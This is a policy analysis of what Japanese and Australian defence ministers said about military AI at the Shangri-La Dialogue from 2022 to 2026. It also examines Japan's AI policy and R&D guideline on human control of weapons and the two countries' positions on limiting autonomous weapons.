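# Japan and Australia on military AI policy at the Shangri-La Dialogue

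## What is the Shangri-La Dialogue, and what have Japanese and Australian ministers said there about AI?

The Shangri-La Dialogue is an annual meeting of defence ministers, military officers and security specialists in Singapore, named after the hotel where it is held. Its formal name is the IISS Asia Security Summit, after the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), the London think tank that has convened it since 2002. Singapore's government hosts the meeting, and the 23rd took place on 29–31 May 2026.

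Japan and Australia are allies of the United States and close defence partners of each other, and their defence ministers use the Dialogue to explain their military plans to the rest of the region, including China. The ministers did not mention AI in about half of the speeches they gave there between 2022 and 2026. When they did, they mostly described it as a source of disinformation or a tool for watching the sea.

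### How the Dialogue works

A head of state or government opens the meeting with a keynote address. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave it in 2023, and Vietnam's president, To Lam, in 2026. Over the next two days defence ministers speak in plenary sessions, usually two or three to a panel, each on a set theme. The Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, counted seven plenaries at the 2023 meeting and six smaller breakout sessions for officials and specialists, all of them on the record. The programme for 2026, printed in the Canon Institute for Global Studies' *IISS SHANGRI-LA DIALOGUE 23rd Asia Security Summit, Singapore* (2026), also had seven plenaries, but the one on China's partnerships fell through at the last moment and the later ones moved up a number. (Hence the Japanese minister's session, sixth on the programme, is the fifth in the IISS transcript.)

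Ministers take unscripted questions from the floor after their speeches. In 2026 a Chinese delegate asked the Japanese minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, about Japanese war crimes in the Second World War, according to *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026), by the Singaporean news site Mothership. Ministers also question each other. Koizumi questioned the US defence chief, Pete Hegseth, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Minister of Defense Koizumi's Participation in the 23rd IISS Asia Security Summit*.

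The rest of the Dialogue takes place in private. *The Shangri-La dialogues*, an article in an Australian policy institute's publication, The Strategist, reports 121 bilateral meetings at the 2023 Dialogue, with 34 government ministers present. Singapore's defence minister also hosts invitation-only roundtables. Outsiders learn only what governments choose to publish about these meetings, often a sentence or two.

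Speeches at the Dialogue are not binding. The meeting requires no consensus and produces no final communiqué, according to The Strategist. E-International Relations' *The Shangri-La Dialogue 2012* likewise said of an earlier meeting that it takes no decisions and issues no declarations. Governments can still make commitments to each other in side meetings. On 30 May 2026 Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, gave a speech about the seabed. That afternoon he and the American and British ministers announced a joint project on equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles, which his speech had not mentioned. The next day he told reporters that Australia would contribute about A$80 million, with delivery to the forces in 2027 (Australian Department of Defence, *Doorstop, Singapore*, 2026). The side meetings are therefore the better place to look for what a country has promised, while the speeches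 are better evidence of how a government wants others to see its forces.

### The terms behind the debate

People use "military AI" for very different things. A program may sort satellite images, flag a ship that has stopped broadcasting its position, or rank options for a commander, and a person then decides what to do. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition of these weapons, though UN negotiators use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The distinction between advisory programs and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice. If a program proposes hundreds of targets a day and an officer has seconds to check each one, the program is formally advisory, but the officer's approval may add little. An uncrewed vehicle is not necessarily an autonomous weapon either, since someone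 may steer it remotely, or it may navigate by itself but carry only sensors.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to military uses of AI. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. These judgements depend heavily on context, such as whether a person is surrendering or a truck is an ambulance, which is why much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about how much human judgement must remain, and at what stage.

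States have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary and blinding laser weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objector can block an agreement. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these systems and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

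The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader than the Geneva talks because it covers all military AI, not just weapons. The United States launched it in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will, among other things, test systems for their intended purposes, keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. It is also non-binding, and both Japan and Australia have endorsed it.

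REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits, each of which has ended with a document that governments can choose to endorse. Japan and Australia endorsed both the Call to Action from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, and the Blueprint for Action from the second, in Seoul in September 2024. Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where about 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the document. China did not endorse it, and neither did the United States, which had backed both earlier texts. Because a state can endorse one document and not the next, the earlier endorsements don't show where Japan and Australia stood on the third.

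### The speeches from 2022 to 2025

Ministers used almost none of this vocabulary in their plenary speeches in Singapore. No minister mentioned REAIM, the Political Declaration, the CCW talks or autonomous weapons in the five Japanese speeches from 2022 to 2026 or in Marles's speeches of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026. Ministers did mention humanitarian law, but in connection with Ukraine and Gaza.

On 11 June 2022, less than four months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Nobuo Kishi drew lessons from that war for Asia in *Speech by Defense Minister Kishi* (2022). Kishi discussed nuclear threats, sanctions and Russian disinformation, but did not mention AI, autonomy or uncrewed systems. Marles, whose party had won Australia's election three weeks earlier, spoke the same day and mentioned AI once. In *Address* (2022), Marles described what Australia wanted from AUKUS, its pact with the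 United Kingdom and the United States. Marles said that besides nuclear-powered submarines, the pact would speed up work on advanced capabilities, and listed AI between quantum technology and undersea warfare without saying what it would be used for.

Neither minister mentioned AI in 2023, which is a little surprising because the Hague summit and the launch of the Political Declaration had taken place only four months earlier. Yasukazu Hamada (2023), in *DM Hamada Speech at the 4th session "Asia's Evolving Maritime Security Order"*, kept to the session's theme and discussed sea lanes, coercion at sea, a new hotline with China, and the risk of damage to undersea cables. Marles (2023), in *Speech*, called AUKUS a "capability and technology partnership" but this time did not list the technologies.

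If a minister does not mention AI in a speech, that is weak evidence about the country's policy. Each minister gets one short speech on a theme, and a war in Europe took priority that year. The next year, for example, Japan's defence minister gave no hint of the ministry's first AI policy, though work on it must have been well advanced by then.

That minister was Minoru Kihara, who nevertheless told the Dialogue more about Japan's own use of AI than any other Japanese minister in these five years. Kihara (2024), in *DM Kihara's Speech at the 21st Shangri-La Dialogue (2024)*, first described AI as a danger. He said people abuse it to produce disinformation that crosses borders easily, and that foreign actors were using generative AI and other new technologies to undermine trust in Japan and its partners. He then said, in one sentence, that Japan was introducing surveillance with "unmanned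 assets" and using AI for analysis, "projection of information" (in the official translation) and "support for decision making". All three uses of AI are advisory. Kihara presented them as part of keeping track of what is happening around Japan, in a passage about surveillance and missile-warning data, and did not mention weapons or say which decisions the AI would support.

In *Address to the Shangri-La Dialogue*, Marles (2024) also spoke at length about rules, asking for "the work of norm building", restraint by great powers and clear communication to avoid accidental wars, but included no passage on military AI. A delegate came closer to the subject by asking whether AUKUS might work with Japan, according to the Australian Department of Defence's transcript of the answers, *2024 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024). Marles was open to this for Pillar II, the part of the pact that deals with advanced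 technology, but said the three members needed to produce results of their own first. The discussion did not cover what the technology should be allowed to do.

Japan's defence ministry issued its 2024 AI policy and its 2025 AI guideline in Tokyo, each shortly after that year's Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore. The 2024 Dialogue ran from 31 May to 2 June, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024), and the ministry published its Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI on 2 July. In 2025, Gen Nakatani, by then defence minister, spoke at the Dialogue on 31 May, and the ministry issued its guideline on responsible AI in the research and development of defence equipment on 6 June.

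Nakatani (2025) did not mention AI, autonomy or uncrewed systems in *DM Nakatani's Speech at the 22nd Shangri-La Dialogue (2025) 2nd Plenary Session*, delivered six days before that guideline came out. Nakatani proposed a "spirit of OCEAN", an acronym for cooperation among like-minded countries across the Indian and Pacific Oceans, and complained about broken rules, opaque military build-ups, cyberattacks and damaged cables. A guideline on responsible weapons research would have suited the speech's call for accountability. Marles spoke on the same day about arms proliferation, and the Australian Department of Defence's *Shangri-La Dialogue, Singapore* (2025) lists a "framework for cyber and AI" among the subjects of the questions.

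### The two speeches of 2026

By 2026, AI came up in almost every session of the Dialogue, according to Mothership's reporters, who watched nearly all of it. Hegseth's address was an exception. One of the sponsors was Helsing, a German company that makes military AI.

The bluntest discussion took place in a special session on strategic stability. Meng Xiangqing, a Chinese general, said that the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of their war with Iran, and warned that the technology could push a war out of control. His figure warrants some caution because he was describing a rival's war. The commander of Pakistan's rocket force, Nauman Zakria, added that AI leaves people less time to decide and makes irrational reactions more likely. A Malaysian security official, Nushirwan bin Zainal Abidin, thought countries should agree on common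 AI standards, as they eventually did in telecommunications, but doubted they would soon. These speakers were discussing AI that helps choose what to strike, which the Japanese and Australian ministers did not discuss in their own speeches.

Marles spoke first, on 30 May. His *Address to the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue* (Marles, 2026) was almost entirely about the sea, and above all about undersea cables. Fifteen of these cables carry about 99 per cent of Australia's internet traffic. Marles described a series of cable cuts in the Baltic and around Taiwan since late 2024, several of which involved ships near the damage or dragging anchors. He asked whether somebody was testing how fast governments respond and how sure they need to be before they name a culprit.

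Marles presented AI as part of the answer. He said Australia was investing in satellite surveillance, "autonomous undersea systems", and data and AI that would let it track and attribute behaviour "designed to evade attribution". Later in the speech, he listed "AI-enabled vessel tracking" among tools that already exist, along with satellite monitoring and blockchain certificates for shipping. But he said the region lacked the political will to share information, pool surveillance and set up joint centres to combine the data.

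Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, but a crew with something to hide can switch the transmitter off or send a false position. Tracking software compares the broadcasts with satellite images and radar and picks out the ships that do not match. It can also look for a vessel that crossed a cable unusually slowly at about the time the signal failed, since a dragging anchor slows a ship down. This may narrow thousands of ships to a handful for an analyst to check, but a ship's track does not show whether the crew dropped the anchor on purpose, or on whose orders. Marles more or less conceded this the next day. When a reporter asked what evidence linked the incidents to the "shadow fleet", the loosely registered ships that carry sanctioned oil, he replied that the grey zone is grey by definition and that the damage would be worrying even if it was accidental. He declined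 to add anything when asked which actors were responsible.

The speech also called for stricter laws on registering and monitoring vessels, better enforcement in ports, and penalties that deter. Marles proposed no rules for the AI. He did not specify how confident the software must be before a navy boards a vessel based on a match, or who checks the match. He gave even less attention to the six large "optionally crewed" surface vessels that Australia intends to arm with missiles, although they are the equipment most relevant to the debate about autonomous weapons. He included them in a list of new warships but did not say how they would operate with no one aboard.

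The next morning, Koizumi (2026) began *Managing Regional Tensions Amid Global Competition*, as Kihara had begun two years earlier, with the danger AI poses to public opinion. Koizumi said that social media and AI can be misused and that disinformation can sway people's decisions. He saw this as a matter of sovereignty because it threatened each nation's freedom to choose for itself.

Koizumi mentioned AI a second time when he described what Japan would do. He said that new ways of warfare using AI, uncrewed systems, cyber and space were spreading across the world, and that it was natural for every country to update its defences in response. Japan would do so too, he said, "with a high degree of transparency". Unlike Kihara, he listed no uses of AI, and the pledge of transparency is the only part of the passage that other countries could hold Japan to.

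So it is worth asking what kind of transparency this was. Engineers who work on AI usually mean by the word that people can inspect how a system reaches its outputs. Koizumi meant something else, namely that Japan would explain what it was developing these capabilities for, "and based on what thinking". Earlier in the speech Koizumi had blamed opaque build-ups for distrust and miscalculation, and shortly after the pledge came a rebuttal of the charge of "new militarism" against Japan. In that setting the promise is a reassurance about intentions. A country could keep it in full, publishing its strategy and its budgets, and still leave its neighbours with no idea whether a human approves each strike. (Marles had used the word in a similar way the day before, in asking China for transparency about its maritime operations.)

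The session's chairman, John Chipman of the IISS, thanked Koizumi for promising to develop new defence technologies "in full strategic transparency", though Koizumi had promised less than that. Koizumi seems not to have regarded AI as a main point of his speech. His summary to reporters that same morning, recorded in the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Sunday, May 31, 2026* (2026), covered the free and open Indo-Pacific, stronger defences, arms transfers and the need for dialogue, but not AI. In the speech, he described the revision of Japan's three main strategy documents, due late in 2026, as part of updating the country's defences. The ministry had already published some of its thinking on AI in the basic policy and the research guideline, but Koizumi cited neither.

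## What does Japan's policy let military AI do, and where must a human decide?

Japan's defence ministry wants AI to find targets, suggest courses of action to commanders and help uncrewed vehicles act on their own. It insists that people keep command, and says it has no intention of developing lethal weapons that work entirely without human involvement. But it has not specified when in an attack a person must decide, so its policy could allow a weapon that selects its own targets as long as a human is involved elsewhere in the process.

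The ministry set out this position in the basic policy of July 2024 and the research and development (R&D) guideline of June 2025. In November 2026 it revised the basic policy in a document called the Defense AI Vision.

### The basic policy

In its first basic policy on AI, the Ministry of Defense (2024) gave two reasons for using the technology. Warfare is changing, and Japan's 2022 National Defense Strategy had made adapting to "new ways of fighting" a central problem for the country's forces. Japan's population is also shrinking and ageing, so the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's military, must get more out of each person. Officials have since repeated both reasons. About a week after Koizumi spoke in Singapore, the Ministry of Defense's briefing *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026) called a fall in SDF numbers "unavoidable".

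The shortage of people affects human control because a military that adopts AI to save staff will want one operator to watch several machines, and the operator can then give each machine less attention.

The policy covers only machine learning, meaning programs that find their own rules in data. The ministry left out older programs, which follow rules that people wrote, because learning from data brings problems of its own, such as bias when the data are lopsided. This makes sense for a policy largely about data and training, but it leaves a gap for weapons. A ship's gun that fires automatically at anything approaching above a set speed may use no machine learning at all. The R&D guideline uses the same definition, so such a weapon could select targets without going through the guideline's reviews, although humanitarian law would still apply.

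The ministry then described the kind of task that suits AI. It has four features:

- People have already identified the problem.
- A correct answer exists, or at least something that looks like one.
- AI can solve the problem with one of its known functions, such as sorting images or spotting anomalies.
- There are enough good data to learn from, though programs that learn by trial and error may not need them.

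If the ministry strictly applied its condition about correct answers, it would use AI only for the factual parts of targeting, such as identifying a ship on radar as a destroyer, which someone can check later. People would make the other judgments, such as whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. That question has no correct answer of the same kind, because it depends on weighing lives against a military advantage. The ministry did not draw this conclusion. It offered the four features as a guide to suitable work and did not require a project to have them all.

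The ministry also acknowledged that AI does badly in unprecedented situations and is less accurate when the data it is used on differ from its training data. The SDF have never fought a war, so their records come from peacetime. The ministry suggested holding exercises to collect data.

The ministry chose seven priority areas: target detection and identification, intelligence, command and control, logistics, uncrewed systems, cybersecurity and office work. In target detection, AI would pick out objects in radar tracks and satellite images, a job that people have done by hand. In command and control, it would improve targeting and present commanders with proposed courses of action. In uncrewed systems, it would steer the vehicle and help decide how it acts, making it more autonomous and better able to work alongside crewed equipment. The ministry did not mean the list to be exhaustive and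 encouraged staff to try AI in other areas. Kihara's speech to the Dialogue a month earlier had not mentioned targeting.

The ministry set a general limit that AI supports human judgement and that whoever uses it must ensure human involvement. The wording draws heavily on civilian sources, including Japan's AI guidelines for business, which advise companies to consider bringing in human judgement instead of letting AI decide alone. This is sensible advice for a business such as a bank, but it doesn't specify which decisions a military officer should keep.

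The ministry repeated Japan's declaration that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that are beyond human involvement. A later government could change that intention, and the declaration covers developing such weapons but not buying them. The ministry also ruled out developing or introducing any equipment whose use would break international or domestic law.

Japan had taken a broader position at the UN in May 2024, in a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The General Assembly had requested a report on these weapons, as Austria proposed, and the UN invited states to submit their views. The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* recounts the paper. Japan said it would neither develop nor operate weapons whose use is unlawful. It has also argued in the LAWS talks that no country should develop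 or use weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". The word "completely" narrows this last category to weapons that no human launches, aims at an area or can recall, which few militaries would want.

### How the R&D guideline works

In its basic policy, the ministry promised to turn these commitments into a procedure for developing equipment. It did so with Version 1 of the guideline, which applies mainly to prototypes.

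Under the ministry's guideline, staff first classify the project by whether the AI's output affects any function "possessing destructive capability" in the system the equipment belongs to. If it does not, the project is low-risk, and the office running it assesses its own work at ordinary progress meetings.

If the output does affect such a function, legal experts and the responsible offices review the concept before the project begins. They apply two requirements, A-1 and A-2. A-1 requires that the concept allow users to follow humanitarian law, including its ban on unnecessary suffering, from choosing a target through the attack itself. A-2 reflects what the ministry calls Japan's "current policy stance" and excludes lethal autonomous weapons that operate with no human involvement. Reviewers check whether the concept leaves room for "an appropriate level of human judgment" and keeps the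 weapon within a responsible chain of command.

If a project fails this review, the ministry cancels it. If it passes, the ministry classes it as high-risk, and specialists carry out a technical review against seven further requirements.

| Requirement | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| B-1 Human responsibility | The operator can step in at the right time, and the division of roles is clear |
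| B-2 Operator's understanding | Operators can learn how the system behaves, avoid relying on it too much and get faults corrected |
| B-3 Fairness | Developers have set requirements for the data and keep bias within an acceptable level |
| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | Records of data, methods and algorithms allow later checks |
| B-5 Reliability and validity | Developers use several measures in tests, consider data that resemble real operations, and plan for security |
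| B-6 Safety | Safety mechanisms reduce the risk of malfunction or a serious accident |
| B-7 Law | The design includes measures against breaches of the law in operation |

The specialists repeat this review at milestones, including before the project starts, before they approve the design, before testing and before the system enters service. Unlike the transparency Koizumi promised in Singapore, the transparency in B-4 lets ministry staff examine how a program was built.

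### Two invented cases

Suppose, as an invented example, that the ministry develops a program to forecast demand for spare parts on patrol aircraft. The task suits AI well because staff know the problem (aircraft waiting for pumps), learn the true demand each month, and have years of supply records. The output is an order quantity, which does not affect a weapon, so the project is low-risk and its own office checks it against B-1 to B-7. Low-risk here means a low risk of wrongful destruction, but mistakes could still be serious. Peacetime records are a poor guide to how fast parts wear out in a war, and if the office missed this, aircraft could be stuck on the ground when Japan needed them most.

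The other invented case is an uncrewed boat with a gun. Its program analyzes camera and radar data and proposes targets, and an operator on shore decides whether to fire. The Ministry of Defense has a real project in this field, research on a combat-support uncrewed boat from fiscal 2024 to 2030, according to its *Significance of Formulating the Responsible AI Guideline* (2025). The program's output affects the gun, so the boat needs a legal and policy review. It would probably pass A-1 if the operator can see enough to tell a patrol craft from a trawler and to judge who else is nearby. It would pass A-2 because a person approves each shot.

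The technical reviewers would then check what the operator sees. A screen that shows only a red box and a "fire" button makes it easy for the operator to agree every time, so the reviewers might also ask for the camera image and the program's level of confidence (B-2). Before testing, they might find that the training data contain few examples of small wooden fishing boats, which the program could mistake for something else (B-3 and B-5). Before the boat enters service, they would check whether the gun locks if the radio link fails, which is the safe design (B-6).

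But an enemy would try to jam the link, and the navy might want the boat to keep fighting. Suppose engineers add a mode in which an officer chooses a type of vessel, an area and a time limit of up to six hours before launch. Within those limits, the boat fires at any vessel of that type without further approval, so no one looks at the particular ship before the boat shoots at it. One set of reviewers could accept this as an appropriate level of judgement, while another could cancel the project, and the guideline gives them very little basis for deciding.

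Classification can also be uncertain. If the boat had no gun and instead sent its proposed targets to a missile battery on land, staff could define the system in two ways. The result for the crew of a wrongly identified ship would be the same, but the level of review would differ. If staff treat the boat alone as the system, its AI affects nothing destructive, and the developers assess themselves. The project needs every review if staff count the boat and the battery as one system.

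### What the guideline leaves open

I think the lack of a measure for "appropriate" in any such text is partly deliberate, because no single figure would work for every weapon.

A crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while planners choosing a building to strike may have days. The ministry could still set different minimum standards for different weapons, but it has not done so. Such standards could specify how long an operator must have to examine a target or how many machines one person may supervise.

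The technical reviewers are the ministry's own AI specialists, who seek outside opinions "as necessary". Internal review makes sense because designs are secret and few outsiders know how the equipment will operate, but the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon. The ministry's guideline does not require it to publish the findings or the number of projects it cancels, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a project.

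The procedure also ends too early to control use in the field. The final technical review comes before the system enters service, and the units are then responsible for managing the risks. A boat that passed its tests in open water might later patrol a strait full of fishing vessels, and the guideline would not trigger another review. The Political Declaration, which Japan has endorsed, covers the whole life of a system.

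Projects that had begun by June 2025 are handled case by case, in light of the guideline's intent and how far the work has progressed. This is a significant exception, since it includes the combat-support boat and research on AI for uncrewed aircraft, which runs from fiscal 2022 to 2027.

The ministry wrote the guideline both to restrain developers and to tell companies in advance what it would accept, which it hoped would promote the use of AI in defence equipment. A company that knows the criteria is less likely to spend years on a design that the ministry then rejects. The ministry also argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date, so it called the guideline a "living document" and promised to update it. It may revise A-2, the limit on autonomous weapons, if international talks produce ideas that Japan wants to adopt, and the limit could become stricter or looser as a result.

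### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the ministry's Defense Science and Technology Board (2026) published a report on AI in command systems and uncrewed equipment. The report does not represent the ministry's official position. The board wanted Japan to build its own AI system for supporting commanders, because it did not think the country should depend on others for something so central. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has been working with the Joint Staff on command software since fiscal 2024, and the board expected trials in the services only after that software enters operation around the end of fiscal 2026. The board also said the ministry should revise the 2025 guideline as it learns from using AI.

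Another of the board's recommendations is harder to fit with the guideline. It urged Japan to develop uncrewed combat aircraft that would fly with a crewed fighter and make attack decisions autonomously in cooperation with it, but did not explain how much the pilot would decide. An aircraft that selects a target and waits for approval would probably pass A-2, but one that attacks under a general instruction raises the same question as the jammed boat.

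The Ministry of Defense's *Overview of the Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (2026), dated 31 August, puts AI first among nine priorities. The ministry asked for a system to help the Joint Operations Command make decisions, including the selection of targets. It plans to field the system early by using existing foreign technology, while strengthening Japan's own. The R&D guideline may not cover a system that Japan largely buys, in which case an AI system closely involved in choosing targets could enter service without the reviews that a Japanese prototype would need.

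Four days later the ministry published lessons from the US-Israeli war with Iran. It concluded that the SDF must keep up with the speed of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). Faster decisions are compatible with human judgement when a program sorts the data, which can leave an officer more time to think, but not when the officer has to keep pace with the program.

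The Defense AI Vision, published on 27 November, has stronger wording on the role of humans than the 2024 policy. The earlier policy required human involvement, while the Vision states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", as Kyodo reported in The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). In *Why is the Defence Ministry in a Hurry to Use AI?* (2026), the journalist Hiroaki Kojima nevertheless saw the 2024 policy as more restrained, because the ministry now wants AI to change how the forces fight.

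The details partly support both readings. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Defence Ministry's New Guideline on AI Use* (2026), an account by a small Japanese news site, describes a plan for people to do more than check AI's outputs. They would set the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to the use and the risk, and intervene when necessary. This could be an improvement, since an officer who only checks outputs may end up approving everything. It could also mean fewer human approvals, because a supervisor who can intervene need not approve each action. The boat that fires at approved types of vessel would fit this arrangement.

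The ministry was clearer about command systems. It said it does not want AI to make the decisions, and that commanders should be able to see, as far as possible, the assumptions, information and limits behind a proposal. It also called for monitoring in service, regular reassessment, checks after updates and a way to return to an earlier version. These measures would cover much of what the R&D guideline omits about use in the field. The ministry repeated that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. It left budgets and schedules to a later implementation plan, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun expects to show in which missions, and at what stage, people will supervise and intervene.

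Japan's three revised strategic documents had not appeared by 4 December 2026. The government was aiming for 18 December, according to *Japan Plans to Revise Its Three Security Documents This Year* (2026) by CCTV News, the Chinese state broadcaster. Drafts made the full use of AI central to strengthening Japan's defences and proposed buying more than 50,000 uncrewed systems, according to Sina Military's *Japan's Planned Revision of Three Security Documents Emphasises AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a September Kyodo report. Those plans may have shrunk since. According to Kojima, Kyodo reported in late November that the government was looking to limit defence spending to just under 60 trillion yen over the five years from fiscal 2027, compared with the ministry's estimate of 70 to 80 trillion.

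## What limits on military AI does Australia support, and does Japan agree?

At the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue, Richard Marles called for new forms of arms control for technologies such as autonomous systems. In Geneva, Australia has supported more modest limits. It wants states to spell out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and to do this within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision. Japan agrees with most of this and has declared that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Neither country was among the seven that proposed in October 2026 to start negotiating a new treaty.

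### Marles's case for restraint

In *Address at 2025 Shangri-la Dialogue Plenary Session 3*, Marles (2025) began with the Cold War, when the danger of nuclear war led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their arsenals. He said those agreements were practical responses to danger, "not acts of altruism", and that the system they created was now in decline. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which was due to expire in February 2026. China was also rapidly expanding its nuclear forces.

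Marles argued that new technologies were also falling outside the older treaties. He named cyber weapons, weapons in space and "the ability to integrate nuclear weapons with autonomous systems". A treaty that caps missile numbers does not limit how far a country can automate the decision to launch them. Marles therefore wanted states to build "a new architecture of restraint" before militaries fully integrated these technologies into their arsenals. He credited the idea to Australia's 2024 National Defence Strategy.

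Acting early makes sense because giving up a technology is expensive once a navy has bought vessels and trained crews around it. But Marles also said that arms control "can only happen" if there is strategic trust, and his speech criticised China for building up its forces without explaining why. If trust has to come first, the technology may well be in service before talks begin. Australia was also moving ahead with the technology. The first Ghost Shark, an autonomous undersea vehicle that the US company Anduril makes for the Australian navy, came off the production line five months after the speech.

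Marles did not propose a specific rule. He was worried about the combination of AI and nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China can check whether the other complies.

### What would an AI treaty count?

During the questions, a delegate asked what the "units of account" would be in a treaty on AI. Nuclear negotiators had elaborate rules for this. For example, if a country tested a missile with ten warheads, every deployed missile of that type counted as ten warheads, however many it carried. The delegate estimated that negotiators spent 90 per cent of their time on such matters.

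AI is harder to count because what matters is largely software. Suppose two navies each have a hundred identical armed drones, but one requires an operator to approve every shot and the other lets the drones choose their own targets. An inspector couldn't detect this difference by counting drones, and either navy could switch to the other's method with a software update after the inspector left.

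However, countries only need to count weapons if they want to keep their arsenals in balance. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans a type of weapon without setting numerical limits. A rule that a person must approve every attack would not need numerical limits either, but it would be hard to verify because the best evidence would be the weapon's own records, which few militaries would show to a rival. The delegate's objection is therefore much stronger against an AI version of the nuclear treaties than against the kind of rules states have been discussing in Geneva.

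Marles did not draw this distinction. According to the Australian Department of Defence's transcript, he said he did not have all the answers and the world was at the beginning of this work, but the problem should not be seen as insurmountable. His model was the AI summit that then British prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Marles thought its ideas could lead to a framework for AI and ultimately to "guardrails" on military use.

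Bletchley is an odd model for this because its declaration did not deal with military use. The 28 countries that signed it, including Australia, Japan, China and the United States, focused on the most capable general-purpose AI systems and singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The summit may be more useful as an example of whom to invite, since it brought rival governments together with the companies that build AI. When a researcher from the UN's disarmament institute asked about industry, Marles said companies must be part of any limits because AI has "industry very much at its heart", unlike nuclear technology, which governments developed in its early days. The researcher had also mentioned REAIM, a closer precedent because it deals with military AI and involves companies.

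### How Australia controls its own weapons

Australia told the CCW in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control", in which control over a weapon builds up in layers throughout its life. The layers include design, testing, legal review, operator training and the orders for a particular mission. The system does not depend on a person approving each target.

This makes some sense, because many errors begin long before anyone fires. An operator with two seconds to decide can do little about a program trained on the wrong images. But the people responsible for one layer may rely too much on the others. A tester might pass a program that confuses fishing boats with patrol craft, assuming commanders will keep it away from fishing grounds. A commander might then send it there, assuming it can tell the difference because it passed its tests.

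Australia has worked with other countries more on legal review of weapons than on any other limit. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Australian Defence Force held expert meetings in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024 on how to conduct these reviews for autonomous weapons. Experts from eight states attended the second meeting, according to an extract from the meeting's report on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024). The eight included the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, but not Japan.

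These reviews are harder for weapons that use machine learning. A lawyer can examine a shell once, because the next shell will be the same. If engineers retrain a targeting program on new data, it may behave in unintended ways, and the lawyer has to decide whether it now counts as a new weapon. Fully reviewing every update would make the military slow to fix faults, but if no updates are reviewed, the approval may soon apply to a program that is no longer in use. Japan's Defense AI Vision of November 2026 at least calls for checks after updates.

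Australian campaigners do not think such procedures are enough. Matilda Byrne, who has coordinated the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Australia, argued in *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* (2026) that the government seems unwilling to place any limits on autonomous weapons. This is overstated, since a legal review can stop a weapon. But Byrne is right that a review only applies existing law. It would not rule out a weapon that finds and attacks people without further human approval if the reviewers thought it could comply with humanitarian law.

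Australia opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in about 2018, when its Permanent Mission in Geneva told a CCW meeting that a ban was "premature" because states had not agreed on what the weapons were or whether they existed. The Mission added that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". If that is true, Australia would lose little by accepting a ban on uncontrolled systems. The harder cases are weapons that are predictable enough for a military to want but leave people little say over individual attacks.

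### What Australia and Japan have proposed together

Australia and Japan joined Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). The same six states then turned this approach into a more formal text, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, recorded ten sponsors of the draft articles in *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, and Czechia joined them in 2025.

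The sponsors based the articles on existing humanitarian law. The United States said in a submission to the UN that this law already contains the prohibitions and regulations that apply to autonomous weapons, so states should explain how each rule applies and how to follow it. Under the draft articles, for example, states would not develop autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians or weapons whose effects they could not control as the law requires, both of which are already unlawful to use.

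The articles also include practical measures, such as limiting the types of target a weapon can engage and how long, how widely and on what scale it operates. A weapon that can attack only radar installations, in a small area, for twenty minutes, is much less likely to kill civilians than one that can attack vehicles across a province for a day. But the articles do not require a person to approve each attack, so the uncrewed boat in the earlier example could be acceptable on its six-hour mission if its commander had good reason to expect no civilian vessels of the chosen type in the area.

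Japan also joined a statement that an Australian diplomat delivered for 21 countries at the UN in New York on 12 May 2025 (Minehan, 2025). It welcomed progress in talks in the CCW's expert group. Those talks were the main effort to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, but Marles did not mention them when he spoke in Singapore less than three weeks later.

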